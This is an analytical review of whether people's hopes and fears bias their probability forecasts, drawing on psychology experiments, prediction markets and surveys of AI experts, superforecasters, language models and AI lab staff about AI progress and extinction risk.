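A third design compares a person with her earlier self. Suppose a pharmacist gives a new drug a 40% chance of approval. She then inherits shares in the company that makes it, and a month later she says 50%. Her temperament and training haven't changed, so they can't explain the increase. But a trial may have reported good results during that month. If a colleague without shares read the same results and moved from 40% to 46%, an analyst would attribute 6 points of the pharmacist's 10-point increase to the news and the other 4 to the shares.

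The inheritance matters because it didn't depend on what she believed. If she had bought the shares, she might have done so because she was already optimistic. A job change has the same problem, and a new job also brings inside information. Researchers therefore need a stake that changes for reasons unrelated to the forecast, and a comparison group that receives the same news. According to Krizan and Windschitl, few studies measure preferences and expectations repeatedly.

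Massey and colleagues asked a random half of the football fans in their study to rate each week how much they wanted their favourite team to win its next game. After adjustment for the strength of the teams, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with predicting a win about 5 percentage points more often. But the fans gave the rating after their prediction, and having just predicted a win may have led them to say they wanted it more. The estimate may also partly reflect differences between keener and less keen fans of the same team.

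### When respondents answer with ranges

All three designs compare average probabilities, and this comparison is much less exact when respondents give ranges. Suppose a survey asks about a technology that some respondents hope for and others fear. The hopeful group's ranges average 30% to 50%, and the fearful group's average 20% to 45%. The midpoints are 40% and 32.5%, a difference of 7.5 points.

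If each respondent has a single probability somewhere in her range, the true gap could be much larger or even reversed. It is smallest if everyone in the hopeful group believes the lower end and everyone in the fearful group the upper end, which gives 30 − 45 = −15 points. It is largest in the opposite case, at 50 − 20 = +30 points. In general, the gap lies within

difference in midpoints ± half the sum of the two widths

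The widths here are 20 and 25, so the gap is 7.5 ± 22.5. If both groups' ranges were 20 points wide, the typical width in the dementia study, the margin would be ±20 points, which is larger than almost every bias researchers have measured. Including sampling error would widen the margin further.

An analyst could narrow the bounds by assuming that both groups' beliefs lie equally far along their ranges. If that position is a fraction λ of the way from the lower end to the upper, the gap is

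(30 + 20λ) − (20 + 25λ) = 10 − 5λ

It then lies between 5 and 10 points. But one group could easily answer near the top of its range out of hope and the other near the bottom out of fear, so the assumption may rule out part of the bias the analyst is looking for.

Comparing the ends of the ranges is safer because it requires no assumption about what lies between them. The hopeful group's lower end is 10 points higher than the fearful group's, and its upper end is 5 points higher. If researchers had assigned the preferences at random, these differences would show that preference moved the ranges. The comparison also works for respondents who have no single probability in mind, as in Walley's account.

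### Experiments on stated probabilities

Some of the earliest careful tests found no bias. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. In the first four experiments, people did not give higher probabilities when the draw would bring a gain than when it would bring a loss. The experiments measured stated probabilities directly, but participants could see the proportions, which left little room for hopeful interpretation.

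Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, returned to the question with soccer matches, where people have to weigh the evidence themselves. They promised participants money if a randomly chosen team won its next game. Participants rated that team's chances higher than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. The researchers treat this as only an apparent desirability bias, because a promised payment also draws attention to a team, and someone who thinks more about one team may find more reasons why it could win. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to draw attention to a team without offering money. Massey and colleagues count this paper among those that conclude the bias is elusive.

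For their 2007 review, Krizan and Windschitl searched for published and unpublished studies that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no control over it. They concluded that the evidence was "surprisingly thin". According to Engelmann and colleagues, the review's meta-analysis found a bias when people predicted an outcome but not when they rated their confidence or stated a probability. The difference between predictions and likelihood judgements was statistically significant. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* points out that most of the supporting evidence came from experiments with marked cards, so it was unclear how far the result applied elsewhere.

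Economists have had mixed results since then. Engelmann and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Mayraz that found wishful thinking. They also cite a later study by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez that failed to replicate that result and found apparent pessimism. Coutts found the bias in one of three tasks. Barron found no sign that people updated their beliefs about winning money more readily after good news than after bad.

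### Predicting who will win

Park and colleagues found that predictions and likelihood judgments also differ outside card games. In one experiment, 101 people imagined a colleague asking about a close football match. They thought a request for a prediction called for a hunch more than a request for a likelihood did, even when both offered the same two answers. In another, participants watched an endurance race instead of a basketball game. Those who predicted the winner again showed more bias than those who judged which contestant was more likely to win.

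The extra bias in the race came from people whose preferred contestant was the less likely winner. This makes sense, since someone whose favourite is ahead will name that contestant whether or not hope influences them. The result suggests that hope can lead people to predict an outcome they would not call likely.

Massey and colleagues studied much stronger preferences over a longer period. They invited 902 American football fans to predict every game of the 17-week 2008 season, and analysed the predictions of the 386 who completed at least 14 weeks. These fans predicted that their favourite teams would win 69% of their games, but the teams won 50%. The fans predicted that other teams would win about half the time.

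Fans may know more about their favourites or choose successful teams, so the researchers adjusted for each team's record, the fans' familiarity with it and the bookmakers' expected margin of victory. Before adjustment, a fan was 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite. After adjustment, the figure was still 16 points. Feedback didn't remove the optimism, which was as strong after four months as after four weeks. The fans became better at telling which of their favourite's games it would win, but they still predicted too many wins.

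Fans earned $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their forecasts of the winning margins. Bias in a single game therefore cost very little. In a week with 14 games, a fan who shifted the forecast for her own team by 7 points would add at most half a point to her average error and lose at most 12.5 cents. The most accurate fan each week also won a $50 gift card, but most fans had little chance of getting it. But low pay is probably not the whole explanation, because Simmons and Massey later found that rewards of up to $50 did not correct football fans' optimism either.

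The 16 points measure how often fans picked their team, so the shift in their probabilities may well have been smaller. Suppose a team's true chances are spread evenly from 20% to 80% over many games, and a fan predicts a win whenever she puts the chance above 50%. If hope adds 10 points to each of her otherwise accurate estimates, she will switch her prediction to a win in every game where the true chance is between 40% and 50%. Those are about 17% of the games, so a 10-point shift in belief would change predictions by slightly more than the study found. Hope could also have changed the predictions without affecting belief at all, as the contest studies suggest.

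### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found little effect because they mostly offered participants something to gain, so they used the threat of pain or loss instead. In a typical trial, a participant saw a pattern and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a possible electric shock or loss of money a few seconds later. The answer had no effect on whether this happened, so participants did best by reporting what they saw.

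The researchers measured wishful thinking as the difference between people's accuracy on harmless patterns and on threatening ones, because a person who sees what she hopes to see will be right more often when the pattern is harmless.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Task | Bonus for accuracy | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Mild electric shock | Judge the tilt of a pattern | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
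| 2 | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Judge the tilt of a pattern | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Loss of £1 | Judge which way eight patterns mostly lean | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Loss of £1 | Find the more common colour among 100 dots | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | Loss of £0.50, or a missed gain of £0.50 | Judge the tilt of a pattern | £1 | About 14 for losses, −5 for gains |

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The average shift in their answers was half as large, because people with these accuracy rates will report a threatening pattern about 46% of the time when half the patterns are threatening.

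Participants in the first experiment also stated their confidence in each answer, under a payment scheme that made honest reporting their best strategy. The effect on confidence was similar in size to the effect on accuracy. On average, participants gave a 48.6% probability to having seen a shock pattern, when the true rate was 50%. The shift is small but statistically significant, and it is hard to attribute to hunches or misreporting. This is better evidence of a change in belief than the football predictions, although it concerns what people had just seen rather than an event years away.

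Ambiguous evidence made the bias stronger in all four of these experiments. With electric shocks, the gap was 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest. This may help explain why Bar-Hillel and Budescu found no bias when the proportions were shown. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A much worse outcome therefore doesn't necessarily cause a much larger bias.

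Larger bonuses did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. In the second, the gap was 16.6 points with a £0.10 bonus and 17.0 with an £8 bonus. People evidently noticed the large bonus, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating more, but trying harder did not help them see a briefly flashed pattern any better.

In the dot task, effort could improve accuracy because participants had 40 seconds and could count the dots. The larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who said they sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias at either bonus. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, and the larger bonus did not reduce their bias. Participants chose whether to count, so the three groups may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that paying for accuracy works mainly by getting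 people to look for better evidence. When no better evidence is available, payment may do little to reduce a sincere bias, though it can still discourage insincere answers, as it may have done in the inflation surveys.

The fifth experiment described the same payoffs in two ways. When participants started with £16 and could lose 50p at a time, the gap was about 14 points. When they started with nothing and could gain 50p at a time, they showed a small pessimistic bias. Some may have been hedging, since an accuracy bonus would partly make up for a missed gain. The pessimism was small and statistically insignificant among participants who described themselves as risk-seeking, which is consistent with hedging by the others.

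Differences between participants also persisted across trials, with a correlation of about 0.5 between their wishful thinking in one half of the trials and in the other. Most showed some wishful thinking, but some consistently showed the opposite. A group's average bias could therefore be near zero even if its members lean in opposite directions.

### Markets on other people's goals

Traders in a prediction market can profit by correcting a mistaken price, so one would expect the market to remove much of the bias. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on Manifold, where people trade on yes-or-no questions with play money and read the price as a probability. The study compared 6,150 markets in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?", with markets on outside events.

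In markets on people's own goals, the named outcome happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for outside events. The difference was largest when the outcome was uncertain. At a price of 50%, people's own goals came true 39% of the time and outside events 47%. For people who created both kinds of market, prices were also 1.9 points higher on questions about themselves.

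Other traders also left the prices on people's goals too high. Nearly all the markets opened at the default price of 50%. During the first day, other traders lowered the prices on outside events by 4.5 points on average, toward the rate at which such events occur. They lowered the prices on people's goals by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of those goals came true. Prices were also too high in markets where the person who set the goal never traded.

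Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. Traders may share the person's hopes, or they may take a stated goal as evidence and know little else about the person. The markets on unwanted outcomes, such as relapsing or falling ill, do little to separate these explanations, because both predict low prices. A trader who wishes the person well will bet against a relapse, and so will a trader who only knows that most of these outcomes don't happen. Prices in these markets were only 0.5 points too high, which could suggest shared hope, but there were just 294 such markets, and their difference from the other personal markets was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

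If shared hope were the cause, we would expect more bias among people who know the person. Traders with earlier contact picked the winning side about as often as strangers did, though contact on a trading platform doesn't mean they were friends. Lack of information clearly affected accuracy. The person's own trades accounted for 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events, and much of this came in the last day. But missing information could make prices inaccurate in either direction, so it explains the upward error only if traders also give stated goals too much weight.

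Chen and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether motivation or lack of information explains the high prices. That seems right, so the study shows that the prices were too high but doesn't measure desirability bias. To separate the explanations, they propose giving observers the same information while varying their stake in the person's success. The researchers also did not preregister the analysis (publish their plan before seeing the data), and traders might behave differently with real money.

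### When the bias is reliable

The bias appears most reliably when people have to name a winner in a close contest. It is usually small or absent when they estimate the probability of a simple chance event and can see the relevant proportions. Between these cases, ambiguous evidence seems to make the bias more likely, and so does a threatening outcome. The evidence on threatening outcomes comes largely from one research team, although that team found the effect with several tasks and two kinds of threat.

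None of these results gives a standard correction for a stated probability. The 25-point effect in the basketball experiment and the 16-point effect in the football study were measured in predictions of winners. In the shock experiment, the probabilities that participants were paid to estimate differed from the true rate by less than 2 points. For a survey that asks for probabilities, a shift of a few points therefore fits the experiments better than a shift of 20. But participants in the experiments mostly had weak preferences and clearer evidence than anyone has about the distant future, so the shift could be larger under other conditions.

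### Experts and paid forecasters

Nearly all the direct evidence above comes from students, online workers and sports fans. The finding about investment managers concerns professionals, but it is only a correlation. There is some reason to doubt that knowledge or practice removes the bias, since among Babad's political science students preferences affected the better-informed as much as the others, and the football fans were still biased after a season of feedback. But neither group was made up of professional forecasters, who may have habits that protect them, such as starting from how often similar events have happened.

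Paying forecasters doesn't guarantee unbiased answers either, as the football fans and the shock experiments show. Chen and colleagues cite research on election markets in which many traders let their preferences influence their trades, yet prices stayed accurate because less biased traders set them. Surveys lack this correction because nobody profits by betting against a respondent who is too hopeful. On Manifold's personal markets, experienced traders (those with at least 50 earlier markets) did no better than others, although they did somewhat better on outside events.

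Forecasting tournaments could provide better evidence, because they have many resolved questions and skilled participants. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to score 55,463 written explanations from a geopolitical tournament, held between 2011 and 2015, for sixty patterns of reasoning, including political preference. A score combining all sixty had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, but this doesn't isolate the effect of preference. Even a separate result for political preference would be indirect evidence, because forecasters may mention preferences that didn't sway them and omit ones that did. Researchers could compare the errors of forecasters who wanted opposite outcomes only if the organizers had asked them which outcomes they wanted.

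## What has been measured among AI experts

Surveys of AI experts usually record what respondents expect but not what they want. Analysts who suspect a bias linked to respondents' preferences have therefore had to infer those preferences from other information, such as age or profession.

### Forecasts that fall within a lifetime

The oldest claim of this kind comes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict a life-changing technology will arrive in the last years in which they could still benefit from it. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the pattern. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing needs it to arrive before she dies, so the claim describes desirability bias in forecasts of dates.

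In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a database of 95 predictions of human-level AI to test whether the predicted dates cluster just before the predictor's expected death. They compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no such cluster. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Testing whether hope of personal survival set the predicted dates required comparing each date with the predictor's life expectancy, because counting the predictions that fell within the predictor's lifetime would miss differences in age. If two people aged 35 and 60 both expect to live to 80 and both predict human-level AI in 20 years, both expect to see it, but only the older one has placed it at the end of her life. If hope had set the dates, the younger one should have said something closer to 40 years. People saying "about 20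 years" at any age is therefore evidence against the claim that they place AI just before their own deaths. Hope could still have a weaker effect, such as bringing everyone's date forward by five years, without producing a cluster before death.

An early version of the data also favoured early dates, as AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, had assembled the collection of predictions. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor had bet on whether, by 2029, a machine would pass the Turing test, which checks whether it can pass for a human in conversation. The collection counted Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". AI Impacts has since corrected at least part of this problem.

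Volunteered predictions would probably lean early even if every one were collected, because people who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect it in a century, and publishers have more reason to print that book. AI Impacts estimates very roughly that public statements give a median date less than a decade earlier than surveys do, a gap that could arise without wishful thinking.

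### Who becomes an AI expert

People's expectations may also differ before they become experts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field. AI researchers who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of tasks. In the MIRI collection, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI.

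Selection can shift a group's average forecast without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a large class of students would, once well informed, predict human-level AI for 2050 and the other half for 2090, for an average of 2070. If the first half are three times as likely to become AI researchers, the average among researchers will be 2060. Each researcher would have given the same date in another career, so comparing a person's belief with her evidence would reveal no bias.

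"Optimism" here means expecting AI early, and people who dread AI can also expect it early. A student who thinks dangerous systems are ten years away has a strong reason to join the field and work on safety. If people join the field because they expect AI soon, it could therefore fill with people who share that expectation but want opposite things from AI.

Expertise explains the gap between the two groups equally well, as AI Impacts acknowledges. AGI researchers may know of promising results that their colleagues in other areas have not followed. Wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, could also contribute. AI Impacts treats the two-decade gap as roughly the most that selection could account for, but that limit holds only if expertise doesn't make AGI researchers' dates later. If they also understand the obstacles better,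 it should, and selection would have to account for more than the observed gap.

The samples were small. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 other people, so a few unusual answers could have moved a median by years. Large gaps also arise between groups defined by something other than interest in AGI. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats the warning that surveys may include too many optimists, but it cites AI Impacts for this, so it adds no independent support.

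Selection by worry is easier to see in a survey of people who came to a talk on AI existential risk at Harvard University, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the event, their mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The questions differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the gap is so wide that who chose to attend probably explains much of it.

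Separating the effects of selection and expertise would require surveying the same people before and after they enter a field. Future AGI researchers should already give early dates as students if selection explains the gap, rather than changing their dates as they learn, as they should if expertise explains it.

### Current estimates

AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sampled people who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that respondents gave a mean probability of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

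The median on that question doubled from 5% a year earlier to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Rounding may have exaggerated the jump in the median. Across the three wordings of the question in the 2024 round, 51% of the 1,489 respondents answered 10% or more, so the middle answer only just reached 10%. About a quarter answered 25% or more.

The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous round. It gave the automation of every occupation an even chance by 2098, so the large gap between the two dates persists.

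AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about one in ten. The views of those who didn't respond could therefore affect the overall mean more than the views of those who did. If the nonrespondents would have given a mean of 10%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 11%. But AI Impacts points out in its page on publication biases that people who ignore a survey have mostly not seen its questions, so their views on extinction have little chance to affect whether they take part. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

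Other panels ask about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, are for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The MIT study defined catastrophe more broadly, to include more than $100 billion in losses, a million deaths, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The choice of event changes these estimates much more than any outcome preference is known to.

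High estimates also don't mean that extinction is researchers' main worry. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. The studies don't contradict each other, because their samples and methods differ. A researcher can put the risk at 10% and still think mostly about false information or job losses. Such a researcher may feel little of the dread that drives the hopeful models of belief.

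### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and superforecasters put it roughly ten times lower. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites this gap as an example of how far human groups disagree.

Motives on either side could explain the gap. Many experts on AI risk have careers and funding that depend on the danger, and they may worry more about missing it than about raising a false alarm. Superforecasters have no such stake, but they earned their reputations on questions where dramatic change was rare, and they might feel that a dramatic forecast threatens that record. They presumably also hope to survive, which would lower their estimates.

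Other explanations for the gap between experts and superforecasters are equally simple and don't involve motives. Experts know the technical arguments better, while superforecasters know more about how often predicted upheavals fail to happen. Selection would also produce the gap, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom spend years studying it.

The trouble with the explanations by motive is that they would have been available whatever the result. If the experts had given the lower numbers, a critic could have said that AI researchers play down the danger to protect their funding and their self-respect. If the superforecasters had given the higher numbers, the critic could have said that they wanted attention. Bayes' rule shows why this flexibility is a weakness. A result changes the odds that motives are at work by the ratio

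P(result | motives) / P(result | no motives)

If motives were as likely to lower the experts' estimates as to raise them, and the estimates were also equally likely to come out higher or lower without those motives, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result is not evidence for or against the influence of motives. An explanation by motive gains support only if it predicts in advance the direction of the gap or where the gap should disappear. Karger and his co-authors suggest that bias grows when nobody can check a forecast, which could be tested by seeing whether the gap shrinks on forecasts that can be checked.

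The gap between experts and superforecasters doesn't extend to every unwelcome outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel how many of the world's ten largest economies will count as authoritarian in 2040. When they weren't asked to assume a particular speed of AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about two, the present number. If superforecasters were simply reluctant to predict bad outcomes, or experts exaggerated them, we would expect their forecasts to differ here too. But the answer is a small whole number, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

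### What experts want and what they expect

A more direct approach is to ask the same people both what they want and what they expect. The 2024 AI Impacts survey comes close. Researchers chose which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 29% the present pace and 34% a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a later survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

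Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median probability that such systems will exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The experts were divided on whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaning slightly toward good, and on whether the welfare of digital minds will be positive or negative overall, leaning slightly toward positive.

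These surveys contain most of the data needed for a first comparison of preferences and expectations. However, Portfolio's account gives researchers' preferred pace separately from their risk estimates, and Caviola and Saad's summary gives views on the moratorium separately from the dates. Neither shows whether the people who wanted a slower pace or a moratorium gave different probabilities from the rest, so it is still unclear whether AI experts' preferences and expectations are related. Kauk notes that the individual answers from the 2023 AI Impacts survey are public, so part of the comparison would take little work.

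Its result would be hard to interpret. Supporters of a moratorium might give digital minds a higher chance of existing by 2040 because expecting them by then led them to support it. They might give a lower chance out of hope, or because they think governments will adopt the moratorium. The questions are also about policies, whereas outcome preference is about the event itself. A person could strongly want digital minds to exist and still want to wait until 2040 so that they can be created safely.

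Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds plausible or important. If this had inflated the sample's estimates, its dates should be earlier than those of ordinary AI researchers. But the median AI researcher in the larger survey by Dreksler and her colleagues also gave 2050 as the year by which there is an even chance of AI with subjective experience. A difference in definitions weakens this evidence against bias. Caviola and Saad counted only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which is a harder condition to meet, so an unbiased group should have given later dates.

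### Graded forecasts for 2025

Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, researchers can also check whether the errors lean in the direction a preference would push them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The organisers had recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

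Epoch does not mention any question about what these people wanted. If most of them wanted dangerous abilities to develop slowly, desirability bias would have led them to underestimate those abilities. They would have overestimated them if a severity effect or a wish to raise the alarm had influenced their forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly low |
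| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | High |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Low |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Low |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Low |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | High |

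The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three decisions by one company are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

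Wishful thinking could explain most of these errors. The forecasters underestimated cyberattack skills and biological threats, which they presumably feared, and overestimated public concern, which many of them presumably wanted. But they also overestimated progress in software, which would speed up the development they worried about. The reasons some of them wrote down suggest other causes. Several expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because of the scrutiny that would follow. Revenue grew almost fivefold, but many had assumed it would double or triple, as such figures had before, and had started from an outdated figure.

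The mathematics forecasts show how strongly news can change forecasts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. People's wishes probably didn't change that much within a few weeks.

The results count more clearly against the opposite suspicion, because people who gave high odds of disaster did not, on the whole, exaggerate how dangerous AI would become within a year. This may not hold for forecasts about 2100, since people could be more honest when their predictions will soon be checked. Within the group, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p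 = 0.39).

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between 35% and 39% of those who answered a question gave a valid one. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, ranging from 87% for software repairs to 58% for revenue. The overall figure is better than the record of many expert groups, perhaps because more careful people chose to give intervals. When a group shares a mistaken assumption, such as slower growth, many of its intervals miss the outcome.

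In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, a period that partly overlaps the one Epoch reviewed. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders predicted in six months typically took six to 18 months.

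Desirability bias would produce this ordering if company leaders want rapid progress most and the public wants it least. Some evidence suggests that the public is less keen. Portfolio reports a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's questions, the public expected less progress than experts 71% of the time. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

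Differences in knowledge would produce the same ordering, however. Company leaders see unreleased systems, experts read the research, and most of the public does neither. Leaders also have commercial reasons to announce fast progress whatever they believe. Superforecasters are the most useful group because they are well informed and have no obvious reason to want slow progress. Their large errors suggest that a habit of expecting little change can make forecasts as inaccurate as a preference can, at least over a year or two.

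### Language models as respondents

Analysts lack an estimate from someone who has seen the same evidence and has no stake in the outcome. Large language models might seem to offer one. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and analysed the answers of 241 models. Each model was asked five times at each available level of reasoning effort, and had to give a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation.

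The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. The agreement among models is not evidence of accuracy. 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, so the answers at least partly repeat published human estimates. If preferences had biased those estimates, the models' answers would share the bias. Developers also shape their models' answers in training and have their own interest in what those answers are on AI risk. Because the models share so much training text, their 241 answers amount to far fewer independent opinions.

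A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at the cheapest price, $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments), and 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so stronger models may give higher estimates, but Kauk's data can't show why. Models from Chinese developers gave odds about 25% higher than American ones, which would turn a 10% estimate into about 12%. Newer models' estimates were closer to each other but not significantly higher than those of older models.

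The 90% intervals are ranges for a probability, so nobody can count how often they contain the truth, as Epoch could for its forecasters' intervals. The upper bound was 2.7 percentage points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the medium one, while the best estimate barely moved, so a survey that recorded only single numbers would have missed the change.

Kauk cautions that a model's output is not a belief. Only about half of the variation in single-run answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was variation between runs. Averaging five runs removed most of the variation between runs.

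Models have one advantage over human experts as subjects for research on preferences. An experimenter can't randomly assign an AI researcher a career or a fear of extinction, but she can give the same model two prompts that differ only in whether the named outcome would be good or bad for the person asking. Kauk used a single prompt throughout, so the study measures the models' answers but doesn't test whether they would change if the person asking had a stake in the outcome.

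## What has been measured among staff of AI organisations

People who work at AI companies and AI safety organisations tend to have more at stake in how AI turns out than the wider field does, and they see systems and results that outsiders don't. Either could explain a difference between their estimates and other researchers'. To begin separating these explanations, a study would have to ask the same employees how likely an outcome is and how much they want it. No published study appears to have done this among laboratory staff. Existing surveys and statements show what staff expect, and in one case how well people judge their own work, but they can't show how far anyone's wishes affected the answers.

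### Pressures in both directions

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and so have a financial stake in fast progress and light regulation. The financial stakes are rising at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. The company plans to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the makers of a video series that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

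Some staff also seem to expect a penalty for speaking openly. TIME described a report for which the firm Gladstone collected safety concerns from laboratory employees in private and withheld their names and employers. Longterm Wiki cites the controversy over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements as a case of contracts suppressing dissent. These accounts document pressures on what employees say, but it is conjecture that shares, status or loyalty have lowered anyone's estimate of the risk.

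Other pressures push estimates up, since safety researchers' jobs and funding depend partly on the danger. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks. This shows a link between belief and employment for one person, but he may well have held the belief before he took the job.

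Outsiders often suspect a commercial motive for these warnings. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that people have dismissed them as marketing, or as attempts to bring in regulation that helps the industry's leaders. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column, notes that OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in 2019 and later released it without incident. The suspicion is also conjecture, and it fits executives better than their staff. A researcher gains little from a rule that keeps out her employer's competitors, and even less if she resigns to give the warning. The employees in the video series said their concern was sincere, but they would probably have said the same if it were marketing.

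The pressures on staff conflict over estimates of risk, but mostly push forecasts of AI progress in the same direction. Rapid progress makes a shareholder richer and a safety researcher's work more urgent, so both have a reason to expect human-level AI soon. If a company's commercial and safety staff both forecast early dates, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

At least one survey team has tried to reduce the pressure to please an employer. AIWI invited staff of six AI companies to answer questions about how their employers manage risk, and told them that making an employer look better or worse would neither help nor hurt the employer. The team evidently thought some people might slant their answers, but the precaution doesn't show that anyone did.

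### Safety researchers in 2021

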